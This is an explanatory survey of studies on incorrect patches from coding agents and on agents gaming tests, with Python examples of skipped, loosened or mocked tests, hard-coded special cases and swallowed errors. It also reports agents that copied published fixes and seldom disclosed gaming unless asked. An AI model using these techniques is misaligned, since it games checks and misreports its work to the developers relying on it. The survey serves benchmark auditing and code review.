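In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues checked repair tools' patches with held-out tests, which the tools never see. They collected 998 buggy programs from a beginners' course in C. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one from the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated tests on the patched programs. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated ones.

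When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break behaviour than to repair it. Better test coverage during the repair led to better patches. Smith and colleagues found that fixes by the students who wrote the programs fitted the visible tests too closely about as much as the tools' patches did. The programs were only a couple of dozen lines long, so the percentages may not hold for large projects.

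Language models can also fit their code too closely to a test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which models wrote a fix, then revised it using the results of generated tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first attempts passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the revisions, 251 passed and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. So the number of passing fixes rose by 22, and the number of wrong fixes among them rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. A fix that passes only after several rounds of revision against the same test is therefore more suspect than one that passes at the first attempt.

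### Comparing agents' fixes with the developers' fixes

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed study of wrong fixes by modern agents. Three agents had together produced 877 fixes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers examined all of them. The agents had not seen those tests, so special-casing is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues began by running every test file in the project, except tests of coding style. They repeated the suspicious tests 20 times on the reference fix to exclude flaky ones. Of the 877 fixes, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed. One changed how Django writes session data in an older format, and Django's existing code could no longer read the result. A test for reading that format existed, but in a file that the benchmark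 never ran. A team can avoid this particular weakness by running its whole test suite.

They then looked for differences that no existing test would reveal. Their program, PatchDiff, generates what they call differentiating tests, which pass with one fix and fail with the other:

1. It runs the developers' tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code.
2. It picks up to 10 functions that the tests call directly, preferring those with the shortest route to the change. Developers usually have definite expectations of such functions, so a difference there is more likely to matter.
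3. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both fixes, the surrounding code and an example of each route. The model compares the fixes and writes 10 test files for each function.
4. If a file fails to separate the fixes and some of its tests fail on both, the model sees the results and gets up to two chances to correct it.
5. It runs each surviving test 20 times on each fix. It keeps the test only if one fix passes every time and the other fails at least once.

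PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 fixes, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' own tests.

A difference from the reference fix is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results:

| Verdict | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks something that worked | 11 | the SymPy check |
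| Wrong: repairs only part of the problem | 6 | a scikit-learn function still failed for some of the settings in the issue |
| Wrong: adds an unnecessary, harmful change | 3 | a repeated line put duplicate entries in a Django list |
| Wrong: contains a plain coding error | 2 | the error-handling code used a name that nobody had defined |
| Correct | 4 | the reference fix contained an unrelated change |
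| Uncertain | 51 | the issue did not specify the behaviour that differed |

Of the 77 fixes, 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong, and half of those had passed every developer test. Only six of the 22 were partial repairs, while 14 broke something beyond the reported problem. A more thorough reproducing test might have caught the partial repairs, but probably few of the 14, because such a test mainly checks what was broken before. In 8 of the 22, the agent had wrongly changed behaviour that the developers left alone, so a reviewer should ask what each extra change is for.

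For most of the sample, the researchers could not tell whether the fix was correct, because the issue was vague. In one issue, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file and load it again. The agent's fix made this work but left the loaded figure without its canvas, the object that the figure is drawn on. The reference fix kept the canvas available. The issue did not mention the canvas, so the researchers could not say whether the agent's version was wrong.

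To estimate the share of wrong fixes among all those that passed, Wang and colleagues assumed that their sample was typical of the 260. The calculation is roughly this:

- 28.6% of 260 is about 74 wrong fixes.
- Running all the developer tests exposed another 23 that PatchDiff had not flagged.
- That makes about 97 of 877, or 11%.

The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total, so 97 wrong fixes would inflate their average score by about 6.5 percentage points. The paper's latest version gives 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the body, and the body's figure is closer to the one calculated from the counts.

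The estimate is 11% if every uncertain fix is acceptable and about 31% if they are all wrong. Without extrapolation, the study identified 79 wrong fixes (the 68 that failed developer tests and 11 more from the sample), which is 9%. The true share could be above 31%, since a small model wrote the differentiating tests and may have missed other differences.

### Stronger tests, and more wrong fixes

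*UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write new tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 fixes that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new ones. The developers who had screened the tasks missed the weak tests because they were looking mainly for tests that were too strict.

The same study found errors in the program that reads the test results. For example, when a test's output ran over two lines, the program could record a comment as the test's name. After the researchers corrected such errors, they found that another 79 fixes counted as passes were wrong. They found 345 wrong fixes from weak tests and these errors combined, including those in SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 tasks. Only some of the 345 are evidence of weak tests. The rest are closer to GenProg's problem with PHP, where the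 tests ran but the verdict was unreliable.

*SWE-ABS* made a much larger search, strengthening the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and applying them to 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the fixes, or 19.8%. The same set of fixes from the leading agent scored 78.8% with the original tests, 77.8% with UTBoost's and 62.2% with the SWE-ABS tests.

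Some of the difference could come from new tests that reject correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference fix. They corrected or removed those tests before the main count, but the 19.8% may still include some errors that they missed.

Some wrong fixes also pass the strengthened tests. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 30 Django fixes that had passed both the original and the SWE-ABS tests and found three wrong. Each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test used. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that if a benchmark counts every unrefuted fix as a success, further valid refutations can only lower its scores.

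In an earlier study, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the fixes instead of testing them. Of 251 passing fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4 on the full SWE-bench, they judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete. They counted 9 more as suspicious because these changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. These 78 fixes made up 31.1% of the total. Of the agent's 112 passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified, 22.3% were incorrect, incomplete or suspicious by the same judgment.

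This count is less certain than the ones based on running tests. A fix in a different place can be correct, and at least one of the study's examples looks doubtful. Django needed a way to iterate over an ordered set in reverse. The study counts one fix as incorrect because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference fix reverses the whole dictionary. But iterating over a Python dictionary gives only its keys, so the two versions should produce the same sequence.

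Aleithan and colleagues also set aside 82 fixes (32.7%) because the issue or its comments contained the solution. Copying matters when judging the agent's ability, but a copied solution can still repair the defect. Removing both these and the suspicious fixes cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97% according to the abstract, or to 5.49% according to the body. The study's counts leave 91 fixes out of 2,294 tasks, which matches the abstract. The 31.1% share of suspicious fixes is more relevant than either score to someone deciding whether to trust a passing fix.

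### Fixes that maintainers would not accept

A project should sometimes refuse a correct fix. Suppose an agent copied the full leap-year rule into every file of the calendar program that needs it. February would have the right number of days everywhere, but anyone who later changed the rule would have to find all the copies.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent fixes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each fix, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project) or ask for changes.

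The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who or what had written any of them. They accepted only 68%, even though the projects had merged all 47. To adjust for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR summarises the result by saying that roughly half of the passing fixes were unfit to merge.

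The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

| Reason | What it means | Is the fix incorrect? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | it does not solve the problem, or has bugs | yes |
| Breaks other code | it solves the problem and damages something else | yes |
| Code quality | for example, it is long-winded or ignores the project's standards | not necessarily |

So these results don't show that half of the passing fixes were wrong. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

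Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes, which shows that their judgements vary. Developers often disagree even about whether a fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches from older tools, and all five agreed on only 118. METR therefore repeated its analysis with a lower bar, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, and the models' scores were still roughly half their benchmark scores.

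METR lists several limits to the study:

- It covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.
- The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and may have recognised old human fixes.
- The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again.
- Newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

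METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that agents can't write acceptable fixes. The agents had only a single attempt, which matters a lot because in practice a reviewer who finds a correct but clumsy fix can ask the agent to tidy it up. That is much easier than discovering a hidden bug.

### Why the rates differ

The studies report figures from 8% to about 50%, but they are measuring different things:

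| Study | Fixes examined | What counts against a fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | it fails a developer test that the reference fix passes | 7.8% |
| The same, estimated | the same 877 | the above, or certainly wrong on inspection | 11% |
| *UTBoost* | 584, for 26 tasks with weak tests | it fails a new test | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | it fails a new test | 19.8% |
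| *SWE-Bench+* | 251 from one agent | a reader finds it incorrect, incomplete or in a different place | 31.1% |
| METR | 296 from five models | a maintainer would not merge it | about half, after adjustment |

The choice of tasks explains some of the spread. UTBoost's 15.7% comes only from tasks where the researchers had already found weak tests, so it is too high for the benchmark as a whole. SWE-Bench+ used the full SWE-bench, which contains many vague issues that SWE-bench Verified leaves out. Studies that search harder also find more mistakes. Doubtful cases were treated differently too. Wang and colleagues left uncertain fixes out of their count of wrong ones, while a maintainer who was unsure could ask for changes. Averaging the figures would therefore make little sense.

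A reasonable estimate is that a typical agent fix that passes tests like those of SWE-bench Verified has a 10% to 20% chance of being wrong. This estimate is based on agents from 2025 and before. It also depends on how often the agent is right in the first place, so it does not apply directly to a much better or worse agent, or to harder bugs.

The odds formula uses a different number, the chance that a wrong fix passes. The same studies give a rough estimate if we assume that every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong. METR's data suggest that this is nearly true, since the maintainers in its study found a valid fix that the tests had rejected for only 1 of 27 issues. Wang and colleagues' three agents made 623 failed attempts and about 97 wrong ones that passed, so a wrong fix passed about 13% of the time. The 30 agents in SWE-ABS made 3,959 failed attempts and 2,184 wrong ones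 that passed, which gives 36%. The stricter tests account for some of the difference. Better agents may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch with a test.

Say a reviewer thinks a fix has a 60% chance of being correct before running the test, and correct fixes always pass. A pass raises that chance to about 92% if about 13% of incorrect fixes also pass, and to about 81% if about 35% do.

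## Ways to pass the test without repairing the defect

The wrong fixes described so far mostly passed a weak test by accident. An agent can also aim to pass the test rather than repair the defect, which is test gaming. Researchers often call this reward hacking, because a model in training earns a reward when the tests pass.

An agent can change the test, shape the program to suit the test, or change the surroundings in which the test runs. Each route breaks a different premise of the inference from a pass to a repair:

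| What the agent changes | Premise that fails | If a reviewer undoes only the change to the program | Trace in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | the same test ran both times | the test still does not fail | a weaker or missing assertion, a skip marker, a new expected value, a stand-in |
| The program, to suit the test | the test stands for the whole of the intended behaviour | the test fails again, as it would after a real repair | a branch for the test's input, or code that hides the error |
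| The surroundings | the change to the code caused the pass | the test still passes | an edit to a settings or support file that the repair did not need |

The surroundings are whatever selects the tests, runs them and reports the results. If an agent interferes with the surroundings, a test may be reported as passing even though it never ran on the program.

Undoing the fix cannot expose a program shaped to the test, because there the agent's change to the program really did cause the pass.

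### Changing the test

None of these versions of the leap-year test fails on the faulty function:

```python
# Skipped
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails on some systems")
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28

# Loosened
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) >= 28

# New expected value
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 29

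# Stand-in for the function
def test_february_1900():
    days_in_february = lambda year: 28
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
```

Skipping or deleting a test stops it from failing without making it pass. This misleads a reviewer who checks that the run had no failures but does not look for the test by name.

The loosened test still runs the function and has an assertion. But the function can return only 28 or 29, and both satisfy the assertion, so the test would pass for any year.

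Changing the expected value to 29 makes the test check for the buggy result. If someone later repairs the function, the test will fail and make the repair look like a mistake.

Replacing the function under test with a mock is the hardest method to spot because the assertion is unchanged. If the test expects 28, the mock returns 28, and the test passes without calling the real function.

Some tests compare a long output with a saved copy, known as a snapshot or golden file. Suppose a calendar test compares the printed page for February 1900 with a correct saved page. Many testing tools can regenerate the saved copy from the program's current output, which here would write the incorrect 29th into the file. The test would then pass with its code unchanged, and the only trace would be a changed data file. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, puts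 regenerating the saved copy in the same category as weakening an assertion.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of five models from 2025 attempting 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that all five had edited test code. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in eight tasks, and the other four did so in one or two each. The models changed expected outputs, suppressed warnings and errors, or skipped failing tests. None of these edits worked, because the benchmark restores its test files before grading.

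That protection covers only the files that the benchmark restores. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a small coding agent, therefore distinguishes edits to those files from edits to other tests. If the agent weakens a test that the grader will overwrite, the edit shows what the agent was trying to do but can't affect the grade. An edit that weakens any other test survives and can affect the grade, because it may hide damage to behaviour that used to work.

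### Shaping the program to the test

Here the test stays as it was, and the agent writes code that suits it:

```python
# A branch for the test's input
def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

# A threshold that catches the test's input
def days_in_february(year):
    if year <= 1900:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
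```

The threshold is far more harmful than the branch for 1900, although it looks more like a rule. It removes the leap day from all 73 leap years from 1600 to 1896. Of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, it misclassifies 76, compared with 5 for the branch and 6 for the original function. It still passes the tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024.

Kim and colleagues give an example from code that calculates the determinant of a matrix (a single number derived from a square table). The change sent any matrix with symbols and at least five rows to a different method. The user's example began to fail at exactly five rows.

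If the user reported a crash, an agent can also hide the error. Suppose the calendar builds its pages from Python's own date objects, and the test checks that the page for February 1900 has 28 days. The faulty function asks for 29, and Python raises an error because 29 February 1900 never existed. This change makes the test pass:

```python
def february_dates(year):
    dates = []
    for day in range(1, days_in_february(year) + 1):
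        try:
            dates.append(date(year, 2, day))
        except Exception:
            pass          # 29 February 1900 disappears here
    return dates
```

The page is now right, but `days_in_february(1900)` still returns 29, so any other code that calls the function still gets the wrong answer. The new code also hides errors unrelated to leap years. Python's dates end with the year 9999, so a request for the year 10000 used to produce an error and now produces an empty page.

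Here too, the agent changed one component so that a faulty one appears right. It could have got the same result by making the page printer drop the last day of February 1900. A more obscure method, which *TestJack* (2026) includes in its guide to auditing benchmarks, is to change how the program compares values so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one. In all these cases, one function produces the wrong value and the agent edits another. A correct fix can also be in an unexpected place, so a reviewer should check whether the function that produced the wrong value still does.

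CAISI found successful changes of this general kind in 5 of o4-mini's 498 attempts, and none by the other four models. In one task, an assertion in the program itself failed because some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion by commenting it out. The five cases are 0.2% of all the runs CAISI searched. Hamin and Edelman describe this figure as a lower bound in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

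The agents in those runs were not given the tests used for grading, but they could still write code that handled only the example in the issue, which a developer's test often repeats. Hiding the test therefore does not rule out special-casing.

To detect special-casing, *TestJack* suggests comparing the constants in the change with those in the tests. The branch for 1900 shares two numbers with its test, 28 and 1900. The 28 is harmless, since any correct version must return it for some years. The 1900 needs an explanation, because a correct repair would add 100 and 400 instead, neither of which appears in the test.

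### Telling gaming from ordinary work

Kim and colleagues published the codebook that they used to look for gaming in their agent's work. It has 17 entries, which fall into these groups:

| Group | Entries | Counts as gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | weakening a test that the grader restores; weakening one that it does not; adding a skip marker; submitting changes to tests only | yes |
| Program | a narrow special case; a broad error handler that hides the reported failure | yes |
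| Surroundings | tampering with how tests run | yes |
| Known answers | downloading the project's own fix; using a hidden copy of it; obtaining hidden tests; searching for the issue's number | yes |
| Final report | claiming a pass without having seen one; presenting a test that cannot fail | no, but recorded |
| Reasons to look closer | any download from a code-hosting site; reading potentially revealing history; editing a file that the hidden tests also change | no |
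| Diagnosis | an empty submission | no |

Simple search rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs as possible gaming, but language model judges confirmed it in only 31. Most of the others were ordinary work, such as reading the project's history or adding a test. The true rate is unclear because the paper gives the share of runs with a gaming attempt as both 2.5% and 3.07%, and neither matches 31 out of 2,499 (1.2%). By any of these figures, though, most of the flagged runs did not involve gaming.

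An agent sometimes has to edit a test because the test itself was wrong. Suppose someone wrote a calendar test by copying the program's output, so that it expected 29 days in February 1900. A correct repair makes that test fail, and the agent has to change 29 to 28. In the list of changes, this looks just like gaming the test by changing 28 to 29, and a reviewer can tell the difference only by checking how many days February 1900 had.

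Kim and colleagues give an example from SymPy, whose functions `Min` and `Max` used to raise an error when called with no arguments. The developers decided that they should return a value instead, so an agent that changed the old test to expect a value was right to do so. The codebook's rule is to check whether the new assertion is true under the reference fix. About five of the judges' decisions were borderline, because the new expected value was as strict as the old one but matched the agent's mistaken fix.

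The codebook's example itself seems to contain a mistake. It gives the new value of `Min()` as minus infinity, but by convention the minimum of no numbers is plus infinity, which is what SymPy returns. So even after establishing that a test needed to change, a reviewer has to check the new value against the specification or the user's report.

People routinely change tests, and *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which human developers modified and deleted existing tests more often than agents did, while agents more often added new ones. An edited test is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself, but it is a reason to read the edit.

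A special case in the program can also be legitimate. Sweden had a 30 February in 1712, after an abandoned attempt to change calendars, so a Swedish historical calendar needs a branch for that year. Britain used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, until 1752. A British historical calendar therefore needs a threshold at 1752 and should give 29 days to February 1700. Both pieces of code would look like the gaming examples above, but 1712 and 1752 have a justification outside the test, which a reviewer can ask the agent to cite. Kim and colleagues likewise accept a branch for a single database system when the bug occurs only in that system.

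Tests that check nothing are often honest mistakes. In one scikit-learn task, an agent meant to check that some thresholds were between 0 and 1, but its test checked that each was at most 1 *or* at least 0, which is true of every number. The codebook records this as a problem with the agent's report, not as gaming. Such tests are too common to be good evidence of bad faith. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found weak or no explicit assertions in 80.2% of them.

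### Copying a known fix

A bug from a public project's past usually has a published fix, which an agent may find on the web, in a newer release, or in a copy of the project's history that continues past the date of the bug. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination and distinguish it from exploiting a gap in the grading.

Copying a fix violates none of the four premises, and the project's developers have approved the code. The pass is still evidence that the fix is correct, but it is poor evidence of the agent's ability, as it was when agents copied solutions from issue comments.

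In one of Kim and colleagues' Django runs, for example, the agent downloaded the project's own change for the bug and submitted the same change to the program. The paper's main text reports that no gaming attempt succeeded, but an appendix presents this run as one that did. Either way, the fix is as correct as the reference fix because it is the same code.

Developers often read old changes to find out when a bug appeared, and the codebook allows agents to do the same, so reading the history is not always copying. The best single sign of copying is the date of the change. A change made after the version the agent received may contain the answer, while an earlier one is ordinary evidence.

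CAISI found only two successful cases of copying in its records, both by o3. Audits of models from 2026 found far more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Another model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. The reviewing model was not told which runs had passed. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's history in 9%. In 63% of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix.

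Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Score with normal access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes were copies, copying accounted for about 55 of its 87.1 points. Restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of the copied tasks without the published fix. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the tasks it had solved without copying stayed solved, but it suggests that agents often copy fixes they could have worked out.

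*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on the same benchmark. It looked for deliberate exploitation of any kind, most of which involved access to known solutions. Among the tasks compared, it confirmed exploitation in 73% of those that Claude Fable 5 passed and 68% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, but in 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The settings and sets of tasks differed between models, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, Fable 5.1 also passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had exploited the benchmark, and at most four of those 24 passes involved exploitation.

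Open models also copy known fixes. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. With internet access, 36% to 72% of all runs passed with the help of a known fix. Cutting off the internet reduced this to 15% to 26%. Telling the agents to work out their own solutions reduced it to 3% to 6%, even with internet access, and lowered their scores by 7 to 13 points. On DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks, the agents also looked for answers in most runs, but at most 8% of runs passed with the help of one.

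Ludwig and colleagues' count includes code that a model reproduced from memory of its training data. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) treats such recall as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when it starts. Whether a model recalled a fix or downloaded it makes no difference to someone deciding whether to accept the fix. Nor does it matter to someone measuring ability, since remembering an old fix helps no more with a new bug than downloading one.

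Gui tested whether agents search for an existing fix when none is available. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the internet, removed all later project history and gave each model three attempts at each task. Nearly all of the eight main models searched for a fix, usually after their own attempt at one had stalled. They began with the project's history, then searched the internal storage of Git, the program that records that history, and finally the rest of the computer. Only two tasks, both among the easier ones, prompted no such search. Gui suggests that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not examine their training.

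Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, found almost no instances of the problem, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have it. That conclusion is too strong, given what Cursor found with the same model. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including internet access, and Jain notes that attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to work without stopping.

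In everyday work there is often no published fix to copy. When there is one, for example in a newer version of a library, copying it may be the best repair, and the reviewer's main concern is whether it suits the older code. Copying on benchmarks can still mislead a reviewer who uses an agent's score as the starting probability in the odds formula. If correct fixes always pass and 20% of wrong ones do, a passing fix has a 3% chance of being wrong when the starting probability is 87%, and a 7% chance when it is 73%.

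A pass is weaker evidence when the agent has found the hidden tests than when it has found the fix. Jain describes an agent that obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. The tests had been hidden so that passing them would be evidence of more general behaviour, but this pass showed only that the agent had read them.

### Whether intent matters

It is often hard to tell gaming the test from an honest but weak fix. The agent that changed SymPy's handling of points disabled a check for cases where evaluation was off, and o4-mini disabled an assertion. Wang and colleagues counted the SymPy change as a wrong fix, while CAISI counted o4-mini's as cheating. The two changes look alike, and the best evidence that they differ is that the issue described a proper repair that o4-mini did not attempt.

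It is useful to check whether the change would make sense to someone who had never seen the test's example. The rule "no century year is a leap year" would make sense to that person because it is general, even though it is wrong. A branch for 1900 would not, because its only purpose is to give the right answer for that year. Kim and colleagues similarly ask whether the change repairs the behaviour generally or only makes the reported example avoid the fault.

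The agent's intent makes almost no difference to someone deciding whether to accept a fix. The branch for 1900 gives the same wrong answers whatever the agent intended. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, similarly treats a benchmark result as invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also uses a definition based on actions. It includes prohibited edits to the tests, whether or not they work, and special-casing an example from the problem statement, but not reading the tests.

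Judging an agent by its actions also avoids relying on its own account. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models that had tried to cheat on hacking tasks described their actions as wrong less than half the time when asked, though some may have misunderstood the rules. People also find intent hard to judge. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if there is evidence of a deliberate exploit that bears on the grade, and call other invalid passes "unearned". When two of them independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate, unearned and violation, they agreed on 31, and one was consistently stricter.

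Intent matters more when judging the agent's other work. An honest mistake in one fix is weak evidence about the next, but an agent that has gamed one test may well game others. Its wrong fixes are then more likely to pass, which by the odds formula makes each pass weaker evidence that a fix is correct. A reviewer who finds one gamed test should therefore recheck the agent's other passing fixes, including those already accepted.

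## How often agents game tests, and what changes the rate

Counting gamed tests in ordinary work is slow because someone has to read each passing fix and decide whether the agent gamed the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this step by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the description should fail the altered test, so every pass counts as a violation.

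### Tests that a correct program cannot pass

Zhong and colleagues altered tests in two ways. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected answer, so the leap-year test might pass only if February 1900 has 30 days. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected answer, so February 1900 must have both 28 and 30 days.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations, and some were faulty. So for the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran each altered test on the reference fix and on the unchanged code, and kept it only if it failed on both. Running it on the unchanged code rules out alterations such as changing 28 to 29, because the faulty leap-year function already returns 29 and an agent could pass the test by doing nothing. These checks removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final set has 349 tasks, each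 in both versions.

A second set has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles. This set did not get the same check because it had no standard solutions to run the altered tests on.

A test that rejects the reference fix might still accept some other reasonable fix, especially if the issue is vague. This seems rare, since agents that could not see the altered tests hardly ever passed them.

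GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench, the agent worked in a whole project with a shell and an editor and could change the test files, while on LiveCodeBench it had no tools and could only submit a function. The SWE-bench setting is closer to real bug fixing, but the 76% applies only when the test is wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 games a test that it can pass honestly.

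GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Conflicting tests are harder to game because they expect two different results for the same input. A simple branch for 1900, for example, cannot return both 28 and 30. An agent can get around this by storing information between calls. In a Django task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call.

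The models also preferred different methods, according to Claude Opus 4, which sorted the passes:

| Models | One-off SWE-bench tasks | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | mostly special-casing | a mixture: test edits, special-casing, altered comparisons and stored information, each above 14% |
| Claude models and Qwen3-Coder | mostly test edits | test edits in more than 79% of passes |

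An agent that makes a forbidden test edit may still leave the program correct. In one scikit-learn task, the altered test required two values to be different objects, when a correct program makes them the same object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the assertion back to the correct one. This broke an explicit rule, so the pass counts as a violation even though the restored assertion was true. The rates therefore measure how often agents break the rules to get a pass, which can differ from how often they deliver a wrong fix. Special-casing an altered test is worse for the user, because it puts the wrong answer into the program.

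Agents gamed the altered tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. Letting them see the failures and resubmit slightly raised the violation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33% to 38% averaged over all the models, while the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

### Newer Claude models on the same problems

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude 5.5 models on the altered LiveCodeBench problems:

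| Model | One-off problems passed | Conflicting problems passed | Both kinds together | Original problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% | 29 of 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% | not measured |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% | 57 of 60 |

Every pass on an altered problem came from special-casing, which explains why no model passed a conflicting one. Sonnet's combined rate of 21.7% is an average of 43% on problems with one wrong expected value and zero on conflicting problems, so it would change with a different mix of the two. A test with one wrong expected value is probably more common in practice than a self-contradictory test, so the 43% is more useful to a reviewer.

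Haiku, the smallest of the three models, had the lowest rate. It solved nearly all the original problems, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain its low rate.

Sonnet 5.5's gaming rate of 43% is far above GPT-5's 2.9% on problems from the same set, but this doesn't show that gaming has become more common. Sonnet had access to files and a shell, GPT-5 had no tools, and the two models come from different companies.

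After each run, Ghosh also asked the model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 gamed runs, including some with a warning about monitoring, the model disclosed the special case in its report. Before that request, Sonnet had mentioned it in 0 of 47 gamed runs, Opus in 0 of 5 and Haiku in 2 of 3. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text.

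A reviewer should therefore ask for such a report, because asking takes almost no effort, but should not treat a clean report as proof. The models in AISI's hacking tests were less forthcoming about their cheating, though the questions were different. A reviewer mainly needs to know whether the model added a branch for one input, and the model can report that accurately without calling it cheating.

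### What instructions change

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four prohibited editing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to the tests. With either of the two loosest sets, GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the problems. With the strictest, GPT-5 gamed 1% and o3 gamed 33%. The instructions did not significantly change how many of the original problems the models solved.

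The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. Moving from a looser version to the strict one reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This may be because flawed tests are harder to distinguish from unfamiliar requirements in a large project. In one task, Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop Django using some outdated setting names, but the altered test gave priority to an outdated name. The agent explained this as backward compatibility and wrote code to match the test.

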